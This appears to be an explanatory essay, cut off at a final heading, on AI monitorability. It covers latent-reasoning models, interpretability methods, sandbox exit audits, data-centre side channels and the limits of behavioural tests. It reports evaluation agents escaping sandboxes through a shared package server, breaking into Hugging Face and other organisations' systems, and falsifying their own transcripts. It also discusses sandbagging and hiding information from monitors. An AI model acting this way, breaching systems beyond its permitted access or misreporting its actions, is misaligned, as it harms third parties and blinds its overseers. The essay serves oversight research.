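Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks AI companies to report the depths of their models through independent third parties. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including prototypes that only company staff use. The third party could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements, and would not need to see the models' designs. Companies would publish how they calculate depth and apply the same method to open-weight models. They could then state each depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth.

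Companies could also measure how well their models perform without written reasoning. If a new design improves this performance much more than it improves the model overall, the model is probably doing more reasoning that isn't written down. Redwood Research also wants companies to test whether they can train a model to hide its reasoning, let outside experts check the results, and publish a policy on how they trade performance against monitorability. It concedes that this would reveal some intellectual property.

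OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has made the proposal more urgent. According to Fortune, The Information reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, which means running some layers repeatedly before producing a token. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That doesn't rule out a larger increase over OpenAI's models just before Astra, which may have been shallower than GPT-4. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models, and that the added depth may have contributed to its lower monitorability.

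*How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes one objection to depth as a measure from Ryan Greenblatt, who helped write Redwood's definition. A low figure may reflect a "dial" that the company has set low but could easily turn up. A report should therefore give both the depth in use and the greatest depth at which the model still works well. It should also give the depth over a whole answer, because in some looped designs a late loop at one token can feed an early loop at the next, so the unread path grows with the text.

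The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving goes further in the same essay, arguing that limiting a circuit's depth restricts what it can compute only if the limit is very low. He calls a depth in the hundreds "a fake bound", and the essay takes him to mean layers. If he is right, a report that a model's depth has stayed the same doesn't show that it can't plan unseen. The essay also cites a study of how long a task models can complete without written reasoning. In that study, 1.3 times as many layers was enough to double the length, although there were several confounders.

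Raschka, who writes about the design of language models, objects to treating looped layers as a special danger, since a larger model also does more computation between tokens. This is a better argument against banning loops than against reporting depth, because reporting depth treats 32 layers run twice much like 64 layers run once. One practical difference is that a company can add more loops after training.

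Depth also misses some hidden communication. Redwood acknowledges that agents sharing saved activations could exchange a lot of unreadable information while adding little to the longest path. And depth measures what a design allows, not what a particular model does. One contributor to *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (neuralese is an informal name for reasoning in vectors) argues that monitorability tests alone overestimate safety, and suggests that companies base their commitments on both tests and design. Redwood's proposal already asks for both, which seems right. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly advises developers to prefer, all else equal, designs that need written reasoning for long chains of steps, until other methods offer as much insight.

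### Models that reason in vectors

The early latent-reasoning models were small research systems. Coconut, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, takes the list of numbers from its last layer and feeds it back as the next input, without choosing a token. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes this as:

hₜ = F(prompt, e₁, …, eₜ)

eₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ)

Here F is the network, hₜ is the vector it computes at step t, and g either leaves that vector unchanged or applies a learned adjustment. After a fixed number of steps, the model returns to ordinary text and writes its answer. Coconut starts as a model that reasons in text, and its trainers replace its written steps with vectors, one step at a time. CODI (2025) learns by matching its activations to those of a model that reasons in text. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025)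 instead trained a model to repeat a block of layers as many times as the user chooses.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested whether anyone can decode latent reasoning steps. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of two small models, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, with six latent steps each, and first checked whether the models needed those steps. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any latent steps, so decoding the steps would have explained little about how the models reached their answers. Earlier work had suggested that Coconut solved these puzzles by searching many paths at once in its vectors.

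On arithmetic problems the steps did matter. Dilgren and Wiegreffe read them by multiplying each vector by the model's output weights, as if the model were about to choose a token, and listing the ten best matches. One problem was to find how long somebody spent on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus. The lists included 30, then 40, then 70, the two subtotals and the answer.

A program then searched the lists for a complete correct solution. It found one for 65% to 93% of the questions the models answered correctly, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of those they got wrong. Solutions to other questions appeared only 2% to 8% of the time, so the lists were not so long that any solution would appear in them. The high figures depend on a generous rule that lets the program take numbers from the question itself. Without that rule, the rate falls to 65% for the best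 model and to between 8% and 17% for the other three, which mostly stored the results of their calculations and not the numbers that went into them.

An auditor usually has no correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also tried to work out the steps from the vectors alone. They took the top number at each step, listed the calculations that could have produced it, and tested each candidate by changing a number in the question. If 30 came from 10 × 3, changing three crosswords to five should turn it into 50. For Coconut on GPT-2 Small, they found a full chain of steps for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass one test out of three, 84% when it had to pass two, and 67% when it had to pass all three. The rates were up to 62 percentage points lower for wrong answers, and up to 49 points lower for Coconut on the larger Llama model.

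These results are encouraging but cover an easy case. The models learned from written solutions, so their vectors probably imitate written steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that a model which learns latent reasoning during its original training may be much harder to decode. Decoding also worked worst on wrong answers, and an auditor cares most about the runs where something has gone wrong. Even when a decoded number changes with the question, this shows only what the vector contains, and the model may not use it.

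Other researchers have tested the vectors' influence more directly. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) altered individual latent steps in Coconut and CODI to see which ones the answer needed. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) uses structural, step-by-step and causal tests on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and concludes that the vectors carry meaningful steps that people can steer. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) replaces the vectors with a fixed set of new tokens and adds a decoder that turns them back into written steps. These tokens would presumably still be unreadable by Redwood's definition, because the original training gave them no human meaning. An auditor would also have to check that the decoder's steps match what the model computed, since a fluent account that reaches the right answer could still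 misdescribe the computation.

### Having the activations without understanding them

Latent reasoning makes activations more important, but they are hard to interpret in every language model. In information-theoretic terms, an observer with every activation is missing nothing, because the activations and the weights together determine the probability of every next token. The observer may still not know what any activation means. For example, replaying a session might show that the 1,207th number in layer 20 was 0.83. Nobody designed that number to stand for anything, and an auditor can't tell from its value whether the model is following a secret instruction.

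*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* distinguishes knowing what an intermediate state contains from knowing how the model got from one state to the next. Ordinary written reasoning often provides both, because people's explanations tend to set out the steps in order. In DiffusionGemma, every word in the draft can change in every round, and later words can influence earlier ones, so an observer could read each draft in full and still not know why the model reached its final answer.

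### Linear probes

A linear probe checks activations for one chosen fact. To look for the secret line about travel insurance, a researcher would run the model on many prompts with the line and many without it, and save the activations h from one layer each time. The researcher then fits a weight for each activation (the list w) and an offset b, so that this formula gives a high probability when the line is present and a low one when it isn't:

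p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Suppose there were only two activations, 2 and 1, with fitted weights of 1.5 and −1 and an offset of −0.5. The weighted sum would be 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the probability would be about 82%.

The researcher checks the probe on prompts that were not used to train it. If every prompt with the secret line is also longer, the probe may pass this check by detecting length, so the two sets of prompts should match in everything except the line. A model can also carry information that it never uses, so a successful probe shows only that the information is present. To test whether the model uses it, the researcher can shift the activations in the direction of w and see whether the model starts to recommend the partner firm.

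A probe tests for one fact and leaves almost everything else unexplained. Researchers need labelled examples to train it, so it can't find a secret that nobody has thought of. A probe that finds nothing doesn't prove that the fact is absent.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for meaningful patterns without labelled examples. It rewrites the activations h as a much longer list of numbers f, called features, almost all of which are zero for any given token, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from those features. If ĥ is the rebuilt version, training minimises:

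‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × Σ fᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. Researchers hope each feature will represent a single idea, because a short list of separate ideas is a compact way to describe a text.

Training doesn't label the features, so a person or another model has to read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and guess what they have in common. Researchers can check the guess by turning the feature up or down and seeing whether the model's output changes as expected. They can also replace h with ĥ and let the model continue. If its answers get worse, the features have lost something the model uses.

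That lost part is the difference h − ĥ, which the features do not describe. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that sparse autoencoders can also have unpredictable gaps in the ideas they cover, and that working out what a feature means is sometimes difficult. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) also notes that the output of such tools needs interpretation.

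### Describing activations in words

Some newer methods use a language model to describe activations in sentences. Researchers train one type, called an activation oracle, on questions about activations whose answers they already know, such as what a hidden system prompt said. The training therefore covers only facts that somebody could check, and the accuracy of the oracle's answers to other questions depends on whether it generalises correctly.

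Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, avoid the need for known answers. Their natural language autoencoder has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. One receives an activation vector and writes a description of it. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. After a warm-up on summaries of ordinary text, the researchers use reinforcement learning to reward descriptions that lead to accurate rebuilding. They score the result as:

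1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 1 means the activations were rebuilt perfectly, and a score of 0 is no better than guessing the average activation every time. The warm-up reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished versions reached 0.6 to 0.8, which left 20% to 40% of the variation unexplained. That percentage doesn't measure how much meaning was lost, because a fact that matters greatly to an auditor might account for a tiny part of the variation, and a description could omit it with almost no loss of score.

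The descriptions can also be false. For example, a description produced from a text about a historical dynasty might contain the false claim that the text names a particular king. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such claims usually had the right theme but the wrong details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes and confirm anything important by other means.

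One of their checks used a rhyming couplet. Claude Opus 4.6 had read a first line ending in "grab it", and the description of its activations at the line break suggested a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, rebuilt activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activations. When they added it at sufficient strength, this worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The description had therefore captured something that influences the output, but the failures in the other half of cases show how incomplete it was.

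The method has still helped real audits. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of that language. The researchers followed this lead and confirmed the explanation by finding faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In other cases, descriptions suggested that a model was treating a conversation as a test. The researchers had no such confirmation here, but when they rewrote test conversations to be more realistic, these descriptions became rarer, as one would expect if they were accurate.

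### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask which of a model's internal representations it could put into words. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the activations at one layer would alter the model's final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts to get a single matrix J for each layer, and then convert an activation vector h into a score for every token:

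scores = softmax(W × normalised(J h))

W holds the model's usual output weights, and softmax converts scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the activations make the model more likely to output at some point, on average over many contexts. Averaging separates a general tendency to output a token from effects specific to one prompt.

When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the count. The lens also listed "halfway" and "done", along with words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness". In a model that researchers had trained to write malicious code, the lens listed "secretly" and "trick".

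The J-space is the researchers' name for the part of the activations that a few of these word directions can describe. They suppressed it to test whether it matters. According to Anthropic, Claude still spoke fluently, recalled simple facts and used correct grammar, but lost its more complex reasoning. This is stronger evidence than a readable list of words, because it shows that the model depends on what the lens finds.

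Most of the model's features lie outside the J-space, including those it uses for much of its grammar and simple recall. The lens covers only ideas that fit in a single token, unless researchers extend it. Its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers it mainly shows the next token.

How serious this is depends on what the auditor is looking for. Complex reasoning seems to need the J-space, so an auditor has some reason to look there for a complicated plan, but a trained habit may not need it. If further training had taught the assistant to name the partner firm whenever somebody asks about travel insurance, the model might do so as automatically as it recalls a capital city, and the lens might show only the firm's name just before the assistant writes it.

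## Checking a sandbox for unwatched exits and missing records

An observer who cannot interpret a model's activations can still record what enters and leaves the machine it runs on. A sandbox is a confined environment with few connections to the outside. If a coding agent's sandbox has only one exit and the observer records everything that passes through it, the record contains everything the agent sent out, whatever its reasoning was.

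Even a perfect network record can rule out a leak only if every other exit is closed. Suppose the sandbox also has a shared folder that nobody records. The agent could copy a customer database into the folder, and the network record would look the same as if the agent had copied nothing.

Closing an exit leaves the observer less to watch because nothing passes through it, but a sealed channel is still in use. If the agent encrypts what it sends through the recorded exit and the observer has no key, the record shows the time, size and destination of each message but not its contents. The observer therefore needs to be able to read what passes through the recorded exit, and every other exit needs to be closed.

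### The check, step by step

1. List every physical and software exit, starting from the channel inventory and adding any service that the sandbox shares with other systems.
2. Close each exit or record what passes through it.
3. From inside the sandbox, send harmless test files with known contents through every exit, including those that should be closed.
4. Compare independent records of the same period, such as the agent's own log, the operating system's record and the network's record.
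5. Count the events that are missing from at least one record, especially those that appear in only one, and look for an explanation.

Two records are independent if no single fault or act of tampering can change both. A network record kept on a separate machine is independent of the agent's log, but a backup of that log is not.

Suppose an inspector sends 50 test files through each of four exits:

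| Exit | Intended state | Files that got out | Files recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web gateway | Recorded | 50 | 50 |
| Package server, which supplies software | Recorded | 50 | 46 |
| Shared folder | Closed | 50 | 0 |
| USB port | Closed | 0 | 0 |

The monitoring recorded 96 of the 150 files that got out, or 64%, but this average hides the main problem, an open shared folder that nobody is watching. The web gateway's perfect result is limited evidence, because a recorder that misses one file in 20 would still catch all 50 about 8% of the time. The test also doesn't cover exits missing from the list.

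The inspector then compares three records of one day's outgoing connections:

| Agent's log | Operating system | Network | Connections | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 900 | Normal activity |
| No | Yes | Yes | 40 | A background script, or a falsified log |
| Yes | Yes | No | 12 | Blocked requests, or another exit |
| No | No | Yes | 5 | A program the operating system didn't record, or tampering |
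| Yes | No | No | 2 | Requests that failed early, or invented entries |

The operating system recorded 952 connections and the network recorded 945, a difference of seven, but 17 connections appear in only one of the two records. The inspector has to match individual events rather than compare totals, because events missing from one record can offset events missing from the other.

The overlap also gives an estimate of how many connections both records missed. If the two records miss events independently, the estimate is:

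(only in the first × only in the second) / in both = (12 × 5) / 940 ≈ 0.06

Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate how many animals they have never caught. The result suggests that the two records together missed almost none of the connections that each had a chance to capture. The estimate would still be 0.06 if the agent used an exit that neither record covers.

### A data centre with seven kinds of exit

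Listing every exit from a data center is much harder when its owner may be hiding some. Countries might one day agree to limit how they use AI chips, and inspectors could use network taps, which intercept the traffic on a cable, to check compliance. The taps would help only if nearly all communication with the chips passed through them. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, examines whether inspectors could achieve this. It assumes that the owner accepts monitoring but will exploit any gap if the risk of being caught is low, and may hide equipment inside the servers.

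The proposal lists seven kinds of exit:

- radio waves and light, including light in hidden optical fibres
- sound in air
- sound in solids, such as racks and floors
- sound in cooling water
- electrical signals in power cables
- electrical signals in cooling water
- people with physical access to the hardware

Some of these channels can carry a lot of data. In one experiment that MIRI cites, researchers used sound to send about 17 million bits per second through 6 cm of steel. The author leaves out a few channels, such as heat and magnetism, because they are too slow to matter for this purpose. The author admits that calling the list comprehensive is a strong claim and asks readers to find gaps in it.

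The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the most information that each channel can carry:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

Here C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the available frequency range in hertz, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Suppose a filter on a power cable leaves 10,000 Hz open, and a hidden signal is as strong as the noise. The cable can then carry 10,000 × log₂ 2 = 10,000 bits per second. A unit of eight server racks has 64 such cables, which together could carry 640,000 bits per second. The proposed remedy is for inspectors to add noise that they can subtract from their own measurements but the owner cannot predict. MIRI estimates that this would reduce each cable's capacity to tens of bits per second.

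The design tolerates leaks of a few thousand bits per second, which makes the defences much cheaper. At 5,000 bits per second, copying out a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would take more than three years, but a 20-character password would take about 0.03 seconds. This limit might satisfy an inspector who wants to prevent secret training, but not a company that needs to know whether an agent has leaked a password. Leaks can also add up. If 100 units could each leak 5,000 bits per second and split the weights between them, copying them out would take about 13 days.

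Inspectors would test the metal enclosures by switching on a transmitter inside and measuring what reaches the outside. They would also take some racks apart to look for hidden devices. If a fraction p of the racks contains one, and inspectors choose n racks at random, their chance of finding at least one is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If one rack in ten contains a hidden device, inspecting ten racks gives a 65% chance of finding at least one device, and inspecting 29 gives a 95% chance. The proposal values a rack at about $4 million, so 29 racks would be worth about $116 million. These figures assume that inspectors never overlook a device, and the proposal's author is unsure whether even a destructive inspection would find the best-hidden ones.

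MIRI estimates that the equipment would cost 0.1% to 0.5% as much as the racks it monitors, excluding guards and inspections. The estimate is early and comes from a three-week research project, and the author recommends having experts attack a prototype before anyone relies on the design. The case for the design also depends on deterring owners, who lose if they are caught even once. An AI agent may not weigh that risk as a government would.

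### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit security flaws in software. Their sandboxes had no direct internet access but shared a package server, which the agents used to leave messages for one another and later to reach the internet. OpenAI knew about this exit and had left it open for another purpose.

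The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | After an alert, responders link unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have gained administrator control of the package server, and take it offline |
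| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was responsible |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
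| 21 July | OpenAI announces the link publicly |

Hugging Face therefore disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement.

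Hugging Face and OpenAI each had part of the evidence. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was behind them. Dubach, in a summary of Hugging Face's timeline, gives the total as 17,613. OpenAI knew which agents it was running, but not what they had done at Hugging Face. The connection between the two emerged when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in its response to the attack, and had also found the name of OpenAI's package server.

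### Alerts that staff misjudged

Monitoring can miss a violation because nobody recorded it, nobody read the record in time, or somebody misjudged what they read. The alert of 27 June was misjudged. The responders had correctly worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and a route to other systems, so a more detailed log would probably not have changed their decision to let the run continue.

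OpenAI responded more strongly on 5 July. It took the server offline, removed the shared login from new research runs and blocked the flaws it had found. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the messages between agents were. The evaluations resumed two days later, and agents found another way to use the rebuilt server.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The signs are easier to recognise in hindsight, especially if staff also deal with many harmless alerts. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

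### Transcripts that nobody read in time

The agents openly discussed cheating and the attack in their transcripts. But OpenAI's monitoring of reasoning traces had focused on internal coding rather than research runs like these, so its near-total coverage of that coding traffic did not help here. OpenAI says its current trace monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident, and a fairer test would use incidents the monitor's designers had not seen.

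Anthropic had transcripts of similar incidents for much longer before it noticed the incidents. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to an organisation's real systems. Anthropic found them by reviewing 141,006 evaluation runs after OpenAI's announcement, according to Defense One's *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (2026). PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic looked specifically for internet access from environments that should not have had it.

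Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic announced them on 30 July, at least three months later. OpenAI identified its own agents nine days after the first break-in at Hugging Face. This was faster partly because Hugging Face noticed the attack and announced it, while the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything.

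Reading a small sample of transcripts would probably not have helped Anthropic. If each incident took up one run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of them. Searching every run for internet access was much more effective. Sending test requests from inside the environments before the first run might have prevented the incidents by revealing that the internet was reachable.

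### Rebuilding the attack from two records

OpenAI invited outside investigators to study what its agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents the findings of two staff members from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits.

The investigators worked from two records. One was a copy of the main message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, and the investigators estimate that the board contained more than 70,000 distinct messages and files. The other was a set of about 1,300 transcripts, including the raw reasoning traces. From these, METR established that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. The figure for board use is close to the number of transcripts that a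 simple text search found. The figure for the attack is probably less exact because it depends on a language model's classification of the transcripts.

The transcripts did not record when each action happened. The investigators estimated this from points where an agent happened to see the time, such as in a website's reply. To test the method, they hid some known times and estimated each one from the known times around it. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

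The first transcripts the investigators received were badly incomplete. OpenAI had selected about 285 by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the attack. In a larger check, OpenAI estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the attack activity.

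OpenAI then provided a broader set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators traced 93 to the exact action that wrote them and six only to an agent. They couldn't trace the last one. METR concludes that the agents in this set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 can't establish this very precisely, because if the true share were 95%, there would still be about a 4% chance of finding no more than one untraceable message.

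The broader set also changed the findings. Only after receiving it did the investigators discover that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

### Gaps and false entries

Some sandboxes reset during the run, which erased the most recent part of the transcript and of the agent's memory. METR estimates that these resets erased the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Two messages in the sample came from an agent whose sandbox had reset. The agent remarked in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending messages it had written, which were still on the board. Other transcripts ended too early, and the investigators could not explain why many agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July.

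Comparing the board with the transcripts could not show how much the agents had communicated elsewhere. The agents also exchanged messages in other parts of the package server and shared files through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that went through the server. The investigators found that figure consistent with what they knew, but did not check it carefully.

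False entries can be worse than gaps because they look like evidence. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of tool calls. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" appears to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small experiments that were easy to spot, but they could not rule out a careful forgery, which would look like an ordinary result. The agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, and they very rarely discussed hiding from people.

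OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless OpenAI means something narrower, such as changes to logs after they were stored. The investigators also found no successful changes of that kind. An independent record of which commands ran would help settle the question.

The message board was not fully protected from tampering either. Agents had administrator rights over the package server by 19 July, the day before OpenAI copied the board. The investigators think it unlikely that agents changed the board significantly, partly because the agents had little reason to. OpenAI is now adding sensors on the machines that run the sandboxes, network controls that work independently of one another, and automated probes that regularly test whether those controls still work.

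There were more than a thousand very long transcripts, too many for the investigators to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

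The two published accounts also differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal solutions to the test. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since many already believed their tasks were impossible. The records are weaker evidence of the agents' motives than of their actions.

OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and so left out the first message boards in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. The investigation also did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. A commenter on the forum LessWrong called these terms extremely restrictive and argued for the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have. METR itself praised OpenAI's cooperation. The Decoder's *After Hugging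 Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

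## Combining monitors and stating what remains unknown

An inspector who has checked a sandbox may have several records of the same agent, such as its tool calls, its network traffic and a summary of its reasoning. The inspector still has to work out what these records show together, and claim no more than that in the verdict.

### Groups that an observer cannot split

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, starts from the inputs that an observer cannot tell apart, which sort all possible inputs into groups. Let P(s) be what the observer perceives of an input s. Then:

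if P(s) = P(s′), every verdict based on P is the same for s and s′

An observer must therefore give the same verdict on everything in a group, which restates the rule on indistinguishable states. Mahran treats the system under test the same way, since it must also give the same reply to all inputs it can't tell apart.

In his worked example, a judge marks maths solutions but reads only the final answer. The reasoning in a solution is either valid or flawed, and the answer is a digit from 0 to 9, so there are 20 possible solutions, in ten groups of two that share an answer. The judge sends each solution to a system and accepts any reply that the judge can't tell apart from the original.

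| What the system can tell apart | Its replies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answers, though it hides the former | A valid solution with the same answer | Passes all 20 |
| Answers only | A valid solution with the same answer | Passes all 20 |
| Answers only, and it confuses 3 and 8 | The same reply to every 3 and 8 | Fails on the 3s, the 8s or both |

The two systems that pass give identical replies, so the judge cannot know whether either one reads the reasoning. A pass shows that a system can tell apart everything the judge can, but it doesn't limit what else the system might tell apart, because a system can ignore differences it notices.

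### Why a failed test does not prove inability

Tests of behaviour can show that a system draws a distinction. They can show that it lacks one only if the system is cooperative, meaning that it passes whenever it can, because an uncooperative system may fail on purpose.

A better judge solves only part of the problem. If the judge also reads the reasoning, a system that now answers flawed solutions with flawed solutions proves that it can recognise flaws. A system that keeps sending valid ones fails in the same way whether it is hiding the skill or lacks it. Mahran proves that a system could in principle imitate any less perceptive system exactly, so we couldn't tell them apart by their behaviour. Treating failure as a sign of concealment can make matters worse. With the original judge, we would accuse the honest system that confuses 3 and 8, and clear the one that hides what it reads.

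Researchers already knew that tests put only a lower limit on a model's abilities. The usual explanation was that testers might not have tried hard enough to bring an ability out. On Mahran's account, trying harder does not help against an exact imitation. If a coding agent fails 50 attempts to get past a network filter, an auditor can report those failures, but has to assume the agent tried in order to report that it cannot get past the filter.

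The proof covers a fixed model, so changing the model may still help. Mahran cites experiments by Tice and colleagues in which a system prompt told models to underperform. Adding random noise to the weights raised the models' scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it damaged the underlying skill. Customers of a closed model can't use this method because they don't have access to the weights.

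### A probe that finds nothing

The same reasoning applies to methods that read activations. If a probe gives different results for two inputs, the model must represent them differently. But a probe can also give the same result for two different representations. For example, a linear probe with weights of 1.5 and −1 outputs 2 both for activations of 2 and 1 (3 − 1) and for activations of 4 and 4 (6 − 4).

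According to Mahran, a negative result proves absence only if the probe preserves everything in the activations it reads, and even then only for those activations.

### How well the assumptions fit real agents

Mahran assumes that a system carries no memory from one test to the next, so the same input always gets the same reply. The coding agent keeps notes, which breaks this assumption. Memory mainly weakens the claim that passing a test proves the system can tell two inputs apart. A system that confuses 3 and 8 could answer "3" to the first question and "8" to the second, and pass if the questions came in that order.

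Random guessing causes a similar problem. Mahran shows that a system that guesses independently each time gets both questions right at most a quarter of the time, and that asking each question five times cuts the chance of getting every answer right to at most 1 in 1,024. A careful judge would also shuffle the order of the questions.

The theory also lets a system use any rule for turning what it perceives into a reply, however hard the rule is to compute. So an exact imitation might exist that no real model could find, since the model would have to know how the weaker system behaves. Real attempts at concealment are often clumsy. In one experiment that Mahran cites, a monitor that read models' reasoning and answers approved 2% to 6% of successful sandbagging attempts when the models didn't know about the monitor. When they did know, it approved 16% to 36%, so it still caught most attempts.

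Catching every confusion would also require testing every input, which nobody can do for a language model. The paper is a single-author preprint that offers predictions but no new experiments. Its proofs are short and use standard tools, so the main doubt is how closely real systems fit its assumptions. The warning about failed tests is better supported than the rest, because even if exact imitation turns out to be infeasible, an auditor still needs some reason to think a system tried.

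### When a second monitor helps

An added monitor lets observers tell more situations apart only if it separates two situations that all the existing monitors treat as the same. Suppose an agent can be in one of four states:

| State | Has it read customer records? | Has it opened an outside connection? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes |

A file monitor separates states {1, 2} from {3, 4}, and a network monitor separates {1, 3} from {2, 4}. Each alone leaves two possible states, but together they identify the state. A copy of the file monitor adds no information. Once both monitors are running, a third that separates {1, 4} from {2, 3} also adds no information, although it differs from both.

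The agent must not be able to alter what the monitors read. If an agent in state 2 controls the network record, it can make the record show no connection, and the observer will conclude that the agent is in state 1. Comparing the two records doesn't expose the falsification, because state 1 is possible and consistent with both records.

Mahran proves that a system can use a channel it controls to hide exactly those differences that no other channel shows, provided the observer checks the channels against each other and the other channels stay accurate. A log that the system cannot write to can therefore expose false entries in its reasoning trace that rereading the trace would not.

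### Measuring how often a monitor misses

The monitors in this example never make mistakes. To find out how often a real one misses violations, an auditor can plant some and count how many it catches. Suppose it catches all 300. If its true miss rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The auditor finds the miss rate that would make a perfect score only 5% likely:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

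If a monitor has no misses in 300 trials, its miss rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. The shortcut for this upper limit is 3/n, where n is the number of trials without a miss. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. A single miss in 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a miss. Even a 1% miss rate falls short of complete monitoring, because over 100 violations such a monitor would have a 63% chance of missing at least one.

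Every trial has to contain a violation, because 300 ordinary sessions without an alarm are no evidence about a monitor's miss rate. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly advises readers of a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

### Monitors that fail together

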